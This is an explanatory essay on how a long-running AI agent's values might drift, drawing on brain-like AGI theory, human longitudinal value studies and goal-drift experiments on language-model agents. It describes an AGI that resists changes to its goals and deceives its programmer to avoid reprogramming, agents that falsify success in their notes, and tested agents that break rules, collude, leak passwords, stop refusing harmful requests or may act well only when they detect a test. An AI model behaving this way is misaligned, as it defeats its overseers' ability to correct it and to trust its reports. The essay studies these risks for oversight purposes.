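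Byrnes's theory of compassion helps to explain the pessimist's last point. He thinks that the human brain learns whom to feel compassion for when people are physically present, and mostly stops updating this when they are absent. Otherwise, people might learn to exploit absent friends, who wouldn't be there to react. On this account, isolation would preserve a person's compassionate feelings rather than directly wear them away, but the person's beliefs would keep changing. After long enough, the feelings might no longer fit the beliefs. Spending time with people would make them fit again.

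If reviewers talked to the Monday agent for an hour every day, it would still spend about 16 subjective months alone between conversations. At normal speaking speed, it would hear about one word every three and a half subjective minutes, which may not feel much like company. The operators could slow the agent to human speed while people talked to it, and could also let it watch recordings of people, sped up to match its own speed. Byrnes expects that watching videos could develop an AGI's sympathy but not its desire for approval, because the people in a video aren't reacting to the AGI. Copies of the agent could react to it at its own speed, but they might have drifted in the same way, and their approval would then reinforce the drift.

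It therefore seems plausible that isolation would make a humanlike agent's values drift, though nobody knows how much contact would be enough to prevent this. If the optimist is right that engineers could remove the need for contact, the problem might not arise.

### Would the agent protect its own goals?

An agent that cares about the future has a good reason to resist all of these changes. Byrnes imagines a man who is desperate to prevent nuclear war and is partway through a years-long disarmament project. Somebody offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He will refuse, because accepting would ruin the project. By the same reasoning, an AGI with goals about the future should usually want to keep them.

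An AGI would have several ways to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AGI could similarly avoid experiences that might change its desires. It could also interfere directly with its own learning. For example, it might build a way to pause each desire update, inspect it, and undo any it disliked, which is more precise than anything people can do to their own brains.

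Byrnes calls protecting one's goals from change a very strong default but says it isn't inevitable. An AGI may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change. Radical teenagers joke that their friends should shoot them if they ever become conservative, but many older people are glad that their desires have changed and think they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that this could be a rationalisation of something they couldn't prevent. Even so, the example shows that intelligent, ambitious people don't always resist changes to their own goals. People also care about some things besides future outcomes, such as keeping a promise because they made it, and an AGI could too. An AGI might also want to prevent a change but be unable to.

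The motive that keeps an AGI's goals stable can also lead it to deceive its reviewers. A brain-like AGI starts out with random motivations and is at first too incompetent to protect them. By the time it is competent enough, it may have picked up goals that nobody intended. Byrnes describes an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop to reprogram it. The new program might make it stop working on a cure, so the AGI has a motive to trick the programmer.

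Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that the contents of a highly capable mind would stay the same by default. He argues that such a mind must have some way of gaining knowledge, and that gaining enough of it changes how the mind works as well as what it knows. The mind also pursues its goals hard, which puts pressure on everything inside it, including its methods and concepts. It will eventually rework or discard any feature that nothing actively keeps in place. Engineers who wanted an AGI to continue not killing people would therefore need to know what could keep that feature in place, and they couldn't learn this from its good behaviour at the start.

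One possible counterexample is a Bayesian reasoner, a program that constantly revises its beliefs by a fixed rule of probability. Benson-Tilsen replies that a capable mind might come to do its real thinking outside the part of the program its designers labelled "hypotheses". The rule would still be there, but it would no longer describe how the mind thinks.

His argument is informal, and it isn't clear that learning a lot must put pressure on everything else in a mind. A physicist can learn quantum mechanics and still love the same people. A capable mind might also find it wasteful to keep rebuilding itself. Benson-Tilsen guesses that whatever determines such a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important sense. This is compatible with Byrnes's position, because goal protection could cause that stability. But a lot might change before then. If an agent drifts mainly before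 it learns to protect its goals, the earliest check-ins matter most, and the Monday agent might go through the whole unstable period in a single week.

### What carries over to language models

Most of these mechanisms need an agent that keeps learning. A language model with fixed weights can change only through its context window and its notes. The comparison below follows from how the two kinds of system work, not from experiments.

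| Cause of change | Language model with fixed weights | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Desire updating, including motivation drift | During training only | For as long as it runs |
| Representation drift and ontological crises | Within the context window or through saved notes | Lasting changes to its concepts |
| Reflection on its own values | Within the context window or through saved notes | Lasting changes to its desires |
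| Motivation hacking | By rewriting its notes or instructions | By editing its code or steering its thoughts |
| Representation hacking | By putting false reports of success in its notes | By reshaping its own beliefs |
| Loss of human contact | No clear equivalent | Possible, if its social feelings need contact |

A fixed-weight model could do more than the table suggests if it gained access to its own weights or to the process that trains its successor. It might also have a motive to protect its goals from retraining, though it would have no updates to its desires to block while it worked.

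It is also less clear what would count as a change of desire in a language model. Byrnes gives the example of his own desire to visit Paris, which exists in his brain even though he has never been. He considers this distinction between desires and behaviour perfectly clear for a brain-like AGI, but fuzzy and controversial for language models trained on human feedback. This is one reason experiments on language models usually measure goal drift.

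Language models could move out of the middle column. Suppose a company retrained its model every night on the day's work and rewarded it for finished tasks. The model's weights would be fixed during the day, but it could acquire new desires from one day to the next, much as the software agent came to like searching archives.

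## Estimating the rate of change from human lives

People are the only minds whose values anyone has tracked over decades, so they are the best available guide to how fast a humanlike agent's values might change. Most studies that track values over time use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divided human values into ten types, including security, achievement, stimulation (a taste for excitement) and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). Participants typically rate how important things such as equality or an exciting life are to them, then answer the same questions again years later.

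Researchers often subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores, because Schwartz's theory is about how people rank values against each other. Scores adjusted this way can't show whether someone has come to care less about everything.

### Rank order, averages and individuals

Psychologists describe value change in several ways that are easy to confuse. Rank-order stability is the extent to which people keep their places relative to each other. Researchers measure it as the correlation between early and late scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the early scores don't help predict the late ones. Average change is how far the group's average score has moved. Within-person change is a shift in one person's priorities, such as no longer putting security above achievement.

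A correlation can be perfect even though everyone has changed. If three people rate security at 2, 3 and 4 out of 7, and ten years later rate it at 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* provides a less extreme example. It followed students for six years and found similar correlations for extraversion (0.55) and agreeableness (0.50). But average extraversion hardly changed, while average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average). If all copies of an agent drifted in the same direction, a correlation between their early and late scores would likewise not show it.

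### What the long studies found

Over short periods, adults' values look stable. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and described their priorities as highly stable, with one exception among women. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (Schuster, Pinkowski and Fischer, 2019) reviewed studies of 25 adult samples. It found moderate to high rank-order stability, even in people who had gone through potentially life-changing transitions, and only small changes otherwise.

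Few studies track people's values for close to the ten years that the Monday agent lives between check-ins. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed young adults three times over eight years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) used seven surveys of a Dutch panel over 12 years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analysed the longest records, which are German and cover 18 years of answers from peace activists and 26 years from the general population.

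| Study | Participants | Time between surveys | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 people aged 20–28 | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people aged 16–84 | 1–3 years | about 0.53 |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | 12 years | 0.44 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 242 German peace activists | About 3.5 years | 0.48–0.69 |
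| Smallenbroek and colleagues | 7,833 people in Germany | 2–9 years | 0.32–0.72 |

The young adults had higher correlations over four years than the Dutch panel had over one, even though young people's values usually change more. The most likely reason is that the studies used different questionnaires. Two of the nine Dutch value scores each came from a single question, which makes them noisy. Comparing raw correlations across studies is therefore risky. Within the Dutch panel, where the questions stayed the same, the correlation barely fell between one year and three years, then fell by less than 0.1 over the next nine years.

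Average changes were also small. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel as Leijen and colleagues but included 10,860 people, many of whom had answered only a few times. Universalism rose by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Conformity, benevolence and self-direction showed no significant trend. At that rate, universalism would rise by about 0.2 standard deviations in ten years, enough to move someone from the middle of the original population to about its 58th percentile.

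Differences between age groups can be mistaken for change over time. Leijen and colleagues found that younger generations cared more about pleasure and comfort than older ones, but no generation's interest in them changed significantly over the 12 years. Leijen and colleagues also cite the New Zealand study as showing that adults came to value conservation (security, conformity and tradition) more, whereas Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite it as showing a decline. Older New Zealanders did value conservation more than younger ones, so the conflict may come from mistaking that age difference for change.

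Overseers are responsible for a particular agent, so they also need to know how much individuals differ. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47. The lowest was −0.97, an almost complete reversal, although careless answers could produce that. If humanlike agents varied as much as these people did, reviewers who planned for the typical agent would be unprepared for the sizeable minority whose values changed more.

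Values can also change and change back. The German peace activists' average rating for openness to change was 4.76 when they were about 28. It dropped to 4.58 over the next ten years, then returned to 4.76 by their mid-forties. Anyone who surveyed them only at the beginning and the end would have found no change.

Back-and-forth movement like this, together with measurement error, probably accounts for most of the variation within individuals. Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute about half of all the variation in their data to change within people, but that half includes every inconsistent answer. Individual differences in steady trends over time explained only 1% to 2% of the total.

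### Allowing for measurement error

People don't answer a questionnaire the same way twice, even if their values haven't changed. This lowers the correlation between earlier and later answers, so the raw figures make values look less stable than they are. The usual correction is to divide by the correlation over an interval too short for much real change. In *Genetic Correlates of Psychological Responses to the COVID-19 Crisis*, a study of young British twins, a range of psychological measures had an average correlation of 0.48 over two years and 0.71 over two weeks. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.68, so about two-thirds of what the questionnaires reliably measured was stable.

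For values, Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite earlier research in which measurements taken six weeks apart had an average correlation of 0.75. Dividing the Dutch 12-year figure by this raises it from 0.44 to 0.59, but dividing Vecchione and colleagues' 0.77 by it gives 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. The 0.75 came from a different sample, so the correction may not fit. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* warns more generally that such correlations can overestimate or underestimate a questionnaire's reliability.

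Watching what people do instead of asking them about themselves makes the problem worse for at least one trait, appetite for risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of this trait, with data from 579,114 respondents. They estimated a reliability of 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Even if nobody's appetite for risk ever changed, repeated scores on those tasks would correlate at only about 0.25. The different kinds of measure also agreed poorly with each other, so they may not measure the same thing.

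### Extrapolating to ten years and a hundred

The Monday agent would do a hundred years of thinking in ten weeks. None of these studies tracked values for a century, so any estimate of value change over that span depends on a model that extrapolates from shorter periods.

In what could be called the full-decay model, no part of a person's starting values is permanent, and the correlation with them falls towards zero:

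r(t) = exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the time in years and τ sets the pace. After τ years, the correlation has fallen to about 0.37. In the permanent-part model, a share *a* of the differences between people never fades:

r(t) = a + (1 − a) × exp(−t/τ)

*Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) introduced essentially this model for combining long-term studies, and Bagaïni and colleagues applied it to risk. The full version also multiplies the result by the questionnaire's reliability.

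Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.80 after three years, with measurement error removed. The full-decay model fits this if τ is 13.44 years. The permanent-part model fits it equally well if *a* is 0.6 and τ is 4.33 years. But the full-decay model predicts 0.48 at ten years and almost 0 at a hundred, while the permanent-part model predicts 0.64 and 0.60. A single three-year result can't show which model is right.

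The Dutch panel allows a better estimate because it covers several intervals. The average correlation was 0.525 over three years and 0.441 over twelve, a ratio of 0.84. Measurement error should lower both figures by about the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio. In the full-decay model, exp(−9/τ) must equal 0.84, so τ is 51.6 years. Extrapolating back to zero years gives an estimated reliability of about 0.56. The permanent-part model, again with *a* set to 0.6, gives a τ of 14.9 years and a reliability of about 0.57. Both models predict a raw correlation of about 0.55 over one year, and the two observed one-year correlations were 0.53 and 0.55.

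| Correlation with starting values | 3 years | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, full decay | 0.80 | 0.48 | about 0 |
| Invented example, permanent part | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Dutch panel, full decay | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Dutch panel, permanent part | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With the Dutch data, the models give nearly the same estimate for ten years, since the study lasted longer than that, but their estimates for a hundred years still differ completely. The 0.60 at a hundred years is just the assumed value of *a*, because twelve years of data can't determine it.

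The ten-year figure depends on the correction for error. This calculation treats anything that fades within a few months as error, though some of it may be real, short-lived change. If the six-week figure of 0.75 is the right correction for the Dutch questionnaire, the ten-year correlation is nearer 0.6 than 0.8.

A correlation across many people is easier to apply to one agent when it is converted into a distance. If the spread of values in the population stays the same, the typical difference between someone's earlier and later scores is √(1 − r) times the typical difference between two strangers. For a correlation of 0.82, that is 42%, so after a week an agent that changed at the Dutch rate would be about two-fifths as different from its former self as two random Dutch people are from each other. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be about three-fifths as different. After ten weeks, the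 full-decay model gives 93%, so the agent's original values would be almost no guide to its present ones. The permanent-part model gives 63%. Any shift that everyone shares would add to these differences.

How worrying these percentages are depends on which population the strangers come from. Random Dutch people disagree about many things, but hardly any of them want to deceive or harm everyone else. The range of values that brain-like AGIs could have may be much wider, and a change of two-fifths of that range could be serious.

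The full-decay model also has no week in which the agent changes unusually. Each Monday the agent would correlate at 0.82 with its version from the previous Monday, which might look acceptable every time. Only a comparison with the original agent would reveal the fall to 0.14.

### Evidence from personality

Personality studies cover longer periods and more people, and they give some support for a permanent part. According to Replication Index's *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), Anusic and Schimmack's analysis suggested that lasting traits account for about 70% of the reliable differences in personality. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) explains that correlations might level off instead of falling to zero because some influences, such as genes, stay the same for life, but it notes that three surveys aren't enough to test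 this.

The same post estimates that personality correlations, corrected for error, are above 0.99 a year, compared with an older estimate of 0.98 by the psychologist James Conley. The full-decay fit to the Dutch values also gives 0.98 a year. The difference between 0.98 and 0.99 is tiny over the length of a normal study, but compounded over a hundred years, 0.98 gives a correlation of 0.13 and 0.99 gives 0.37.

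Even the longest personality studies end well short of a century. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and 50 years later. The Monday agent would pass the 50-year mark in five weeks.

### Can a mind predict its own changes?

Reviewers could ask the agent how much it expects its values to change, but people seem to be bad at predicting this about themselves. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some answered questions about their personality or values as they thought they would in ten years, and others as they thought they would have ten years earlier. Both young and old people expected to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered changing over the last one.

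Errors of memory may explain part of the result, since nobody had recorded what the participants valued ten years earlier and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Asking for a single forecast can also hide the change people expect. Suppose someone knows that their interest in achievement will move by one point, but not whether it will go up or down. Their best single forecast is that it will stay the same, so they would appear to expect no change. A fairer test would ask people how far they might move in either direction.

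Neither objection shows that people are good at predicting their own values. An agent could therefore sincerely tell its reviewers that its values will be much the same next Monday and still be wrong. Reviewers would learn more by asking how much its values had changed over its last ten years and checking the answer against the record.

### Why an agent might not change at the human rate

The people in these studies led unusually settled lives. Most of the long-term data come from the Netherlands and Germany, which were rich and peaceful throughout. Leijen and colleagues also included only people who completed all seven surveys, about 24% of the original sample. People whose lives were badly disrupted were probably more likely to drop out, and their values may have changed more. The remaining participants averaged 50 years old at the start, and only 106 of the 1,599 were Millennials, the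 generation whose values changed most.

Parenthood, illness and retirement can change a person's values, and the agent would go through none of them. But it would also lack the family, friends and colleagues who help keep a person's values steady. Without either set of influences, the agent's values could change faster or slower than a person's, and the human data can't show which.

The estimate also depends on whether values settle with age or keep responding to events. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) call these the "age stability" and "situational influence" hypotheses in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*. If values change mainly in response to events, an agent that sees only a week of them might change less than a person does in ten years. But the agent could read about a thousand wars and bereavements in that week, and nobody knows how well reading about them substitutes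 for living through them.

A permanent part of human values might have an equivalent in a brain-like AGI, whose reward function could stay fixed much as a person's genes do. But adults have already spent decades under the influence of their genes before they are first surveyed, while the values of an AGI that had only recently finished training might still change a lot. A fixed reward function with loopholes would also keep pushing the AGI towards exploiting them.

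The questionnaires also measure very general values, while overseers will often care about something specific, such as whether an agent reports its own mistakes. In personality research, *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) found that narrow traits were less stable than broad ones, though some of that difference may be measurement error, since narrow scales are often less reliable. Even so, a stable score for benevolence would be weak evidence that an agent's attitude to reporting mistakes had stayed the same.

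### Rigidity instead of drift

In both models, the pace of change doesn't depend on how much a mind has already experienced. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that minds become less flexible with experience, much as large software systems become harder to modify after years of changes. He thinks very experienced ems would eventually become too inflexible to compete with younger ones and would have to retire. An agent that lost flexibility in this way might change a lot in its first few weeks and then hardly at all.

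Human data partly support this. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies and adjusted the results to a common interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation between earlier and later trait scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and levelled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Values seem to stabilize with age in a similar way. *Stability and change of basic personal values* found correlations of only 0.30 to 0.56 over three years in late adolescence. In the Dutch panel, the average 12-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for baby boomers.

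But the trend doesn't continue for life. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found that the stability of personality rises and then falls with age. Leijen and colleagues also saw a slight dip in the stability of values in their oldest generation, though it wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that awareness of death might be changing older people's priorities, or that cognitive decline might be making their answers less reliable. An agent without an ageing body might avoid both, in which case its values could keep becoming more fixed for longer than a person's do.

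Rigidity could change the extrapolation a lot. Suppose the Dutch full-decay rate applied at first but halved with every ten years of experience (an invented figure). The correlation would be 0.87 after ten years and would level off at about 0.76, instead of falling to 0.14 after a hundred years. Rigidity can therefore produce the same flat curve as a permanent part, even if no value is permanent to begin with.

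Rigid values would make an agent more predictable, but not necessarily safer. If its values had gone wrong before they became fixed, more experience would be unlikely to correct them, and its overseers might find them hard to correct by retraining. The stage of life an agent resembles when it starts work would therefore matter a great deal. A newly trained AGI might have an adult's knowledge and skills but values as unsettled as a teenager's. The Dutch averages, which come mostly from middle-aged people, would then make it look much more stable than it was.

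## What experiments on language-model agents show

Researchers can start a language-model agent twenty times from the same state, which they can't do with a person. They can vary only the length of its job or the messages it receives, then check whether it still pursues its goal at the end. This lets them test whether long operation alone makes an agent drift from its goal or whether something else has to happen too. Most of these experiments measure goal drift in models with fixed weights, so they are only indirect evidence about the Monday agent.

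### A fund manager with two goals

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, sets a single goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each step, which represents a quarter of a year, the agent receives a budget, looks up emissions, and buys or sells stocks. The polluting stocks grow much faster than the clean ones, so the agent can't maximise profit and minimise emissions at the same time.

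Arike and colleagues tried to pull the agent off its goal in two ways. First, they sent it news stories and emails that argued for a competing goal. A pension fund might complain that low returns were hurting its retirees, for example, but no message ever told the agent to change its goal. Second, they gave the agent a temporary goal to test whether it would start treating a means as an end. The system prompt told it to maximise profit until its fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions, and the agent had to notice for itself when the fund had reached the target.

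The main drift score compares an agent's investments under pressure with those it makes in an undisturbed run. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. A separate inaction score measures how much unsuitable stock the agent fails to sell after the switch.

When the prompt merely stated the goal, pressure was enough to cause drift in all four models. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences telling the agent that the stated goal was its only goal sharply reduced the drift. Some of the drift may therefore have come from doubt about the fund's goals.

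The temporary goal caused drift even with the emphatic prompt, and longer profit phases caused more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least, and its purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, including some that followed 64 quarters of chasing profit and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest setting, it kept to its goal almost perfectly past 100,000 tokens, and its only lapses were small failures to sell old holdings.

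Arike and colleagues tested whether length itself caused the drift by replacing the whole profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared. Then they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense, and drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, whatever it was. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. But it fits the idea that an agent's actions during a long run affect drift more than the run's length does.

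### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. It used an even more explicit prompt and a score that let an agent recover fully from a lapse. During 30 quarters of pressure, the drift scores of all the newer models stayed at or very near zero, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

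Menon and colleagues then took one of the runs in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted direct pressure, mostly kept drifting. Versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting often identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, the record began with 32 quarters spent pursuing a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The other models generally spent new money correctly but kept inherited stocks that didn't fit the assigned goal.

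These results depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's record. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue was less confusing than running a fund.

In another test, after a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues edited its system prompt to demand low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This was a failure to follow instructions, but an observer unaware of the edit would have judged both models steady. Continuing an established pattern can therefore look like drift in one experiment and stability in another. Arike and colleagues similarly note that an agent under simple pressure can stay on its goal just by repeating its first few answers.

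Inherited drift could matter for copies that share a memory, because a new copy would be free of drift only until it read what the others had written.

### Why a broken instruction is weak evidence of changed values

In these simulations, the model gets its goal from a sentence in the prompt. It had no particular attachment to Apex Capital's emissions before reading that sentence, and would have accepted the opposite goal as readily. If it later loses track of the sentence, its values may not have changed, just as an office temp's character hasn't changed if they forget that a client wants everything sent by post.

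An agent can also break an instruction that it still has. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes "state drift", in which an agent acts on an outdated version of a fact or constraint even though the current version is in its context. For example, after a manager raises a spending limit from $500 to $800, the agent might keep rejecting $600 purchases with both messages in its context. Even a model built to reason about text has trouble telling such failures apart from others. When a judge from a different model family reviewed the same cases, its agreement with the original judge was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

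An agent may start breaking an instruction because it conflicts with values the agent already had. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a series of 12 tasks and a rule that put one value ahead of another. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code favoured security. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. There was no such trend when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Most likely, training had already given the model a preference for security, and the comments gave it more and more reason to act on that preference. If so, an overseer who saw only the broken rule could wrongly conclude that the model's values had shifted.

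Trained values did not always hold. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from protecting privacy when comments urged it to keep the data useful. In one test, some agents broke the rule even without comments, apparently because they were bad at following it.

The model's weights were fixed in these experiments, so any change was in the text it was reading. Clearing the context after the ninth task and restating the rule would therefore return the agent to its state at the first task, when it obeyed the rule.

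### Arguments, books and stated beliefs

The reading and arguing an agent does during long work could change its opinions without affecting its assigned goal. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. They also tested behaviour by offering the models tools or actions that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant.

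After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. When the other model set out to persuade it with relevant facts, it did so in 72.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of the debates but its behaviour in 40.0%, so anyone relying on what it said would have underestimated the change.

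Reading had smaller effects. Models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own web research instead, it changed only 1.7%, which suggests that little of its shift after reading was random inconsistency.

Geng and colleagues blacked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, and this did not consistently reduce the shift, so no particular fact seems to be the cause. They think the models responded to the general outlook of a text. If so, reviewers couldn't protect an agent's view of a subject just by keeping material about that subject away from it.

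Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each activity and didn't test whether the changes lasted. The length of the activity mattered in some cases. In a persuasive conversation, stated beliefs moved early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing.

### Agents that keep memories

Many agents now save notes from one job and consult them in the next, which brings them a little closer to the Monday agent. Changes in their behaviour are easy to misread. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant on 20 months of messages from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse. The assistant broke more and more rules about privacy and unauthorised promises, but so did one with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

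To separate the agent's history from its test, Al-Tawaha and colleagues built up its memory from a stream of ordinary work, such as the correspondence of a medical practice, and took a read-only copy every 200 messages. They ran the same 40 test requests with each copy and counted a violation only if the same model behaved safely without the memory. Violations generally became more common as the memory grew. The rate reached about 30% to 50% with memory systems that search widely through old material, but usually stayed between 10% and 20% with a system that kept only recent messages. The requests had already caused trouble in a trial run, so the rates in everyday use would be lower.

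The trend also appeared in coding assistants built on four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which exposed passwords more often as their memories filled with unrelated, harmless work. Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of tests on one platform and 30% on another.

A medical assistant that answers one patient with details from another's file has mixed up its records, but it doesn't necessarily care less about privacy. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes behavior that looks more like a change of character. The researchers stored notes that a user was, for example, impatient or careful with money, then gave the agent professional tasks where this was irrelevant. In a stress test of 105 scenarios, such notes led eight models to choose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with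 5% to 12% for neutral notes. However, the disposition was in the notes, so deleting them would have removed it.

A record of past rewards in an agent's context can change how it behaves on later tasks. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model to use a software tool for hard mathematics, then had it solve easy problems where the tool was unnecessary and using it reduced the reward. A record of the model's choices and rewards stayed in its context. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Avoiding the tool was right for easy problems, but the model did the same on hard ones, where, by the experiment's scoring, it saved about 0.2 points per problem and lost about 0.7 in missed rewards.

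In a companion experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Training had made them reluctant, but when a few colluders were enough to succeed, early successes led more agents to join. When nearly everyone had to take part, early failures discouraged them. The same agents could therefore behave worse or better with experience, depending on whether colluding worked.

### Agents that change their own weights

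*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) covers experiments on both memory and self-training. In the memory experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B drew lessons about fixing software from three rounds of ordinary work. It had refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the lessons in its context.

The change was sometimes sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's safety scores held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and then begun treating refunds as the way to please customers. Nothing in the first 50 rounds would have led an observer to expect the collapse.

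Shao and colleagues studied self-training in models that set themselves coding problems and updated their weights by trying to solve them. They tested the safety of two models every ten steps over 200 training steps. Safety declined steadily in both, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. A separate agent, which had taught itself to operate a computer, lost its caution about phishing websites and carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused. Further safety training restored only part of the safety that one of the coding models had lost.

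Of these experiments, self-training most resembles desire updating in a brain-like AGI, because clearing the context would not undo its effects. It still doesn't show that the models came to want anything new. A model that stops refusing harmful requests may only have lost a trained habit that its new training never exercised. The difference matters for predicting what the model will do next, because an agent with a new aim would pursue it in situations where one that had only lost a habit would do nothing unusual.

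The table sorts the studies by what changed. The last column mostly follows from how the systems work.

| Study | What accumulated | What changed | Would it survive a cleared context and deleted notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | The agent's own trading record | Behaviour under instructions | No |
| Menon and colleagues | Mostly another agent's record | Behaviour under instructions | No |
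| Saebo and colleagues | Coding tasks and comments | Behaviour under instructions | No |
| Geng and colleagues | Arguments or reading | Stated beliefs and choices | No |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Notes from harmless work | Safety of behaviour | No |
| Dabas and colleagues | Notes on a user's character | Choices in unrelated tasks | No |
| Han and colleagues | A record of rewards | Trained behaviour | No |
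| Shao and colleagues, memory | Lessons from past work | Refusals and treatment of customers | No |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Updates to the weights | Lasting dispositions | Yes |

### Why a hundred thousand tokens is not ten years

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record covers more than 18 years of simulated trading, but its 100,000 tokens amount to less than three hours of human thought at ten words a second. Much of that text was market news the agent only had to read. The Monday agent would process the same amount in about 19 seconds, and would do so more than 31,000 times by the next Monday.

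Small risks that an experiment can't detect could add up over a week like that. If an agent shows no drift in 240 independent runs, the true rate of drift is probably below about 1.2% per run. Even if the rate were one in 10,000, the chance of at least one episode of drift over 31,000 such stretches would exceed 95%. Clearing the context would end such an episode in a language model, but a brain-like AGI might carry the drift into everything it did afterwards.

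A model with fixed weights does not update its desires, so experiments on it cannot test for lasting changes of desire, however many runs they include.

The agents may also have behaved well because they recognised a test. Menon and colleagues saw explicit signs of this in some transcripts from an experiment in which the system prompt and the user gave contradictory goals. The choices were also artificially clear, because the agent had to pick between two goals at each step. An agent at work for years would meet many situations that its instructions didn't cover.

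### The experiment that would come closest

A better experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. The agent would update its weights as it worked, as in Shao and colleagues' self-training experiments, and also keep notes. It would work for weeks on varied tasks with little human contact. Every day, the researchers would save a snapshot and give it the same tests they gave the original agent, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their copies of an agent's memory. The running agent would never see the tests, so it couldn't learn from them.

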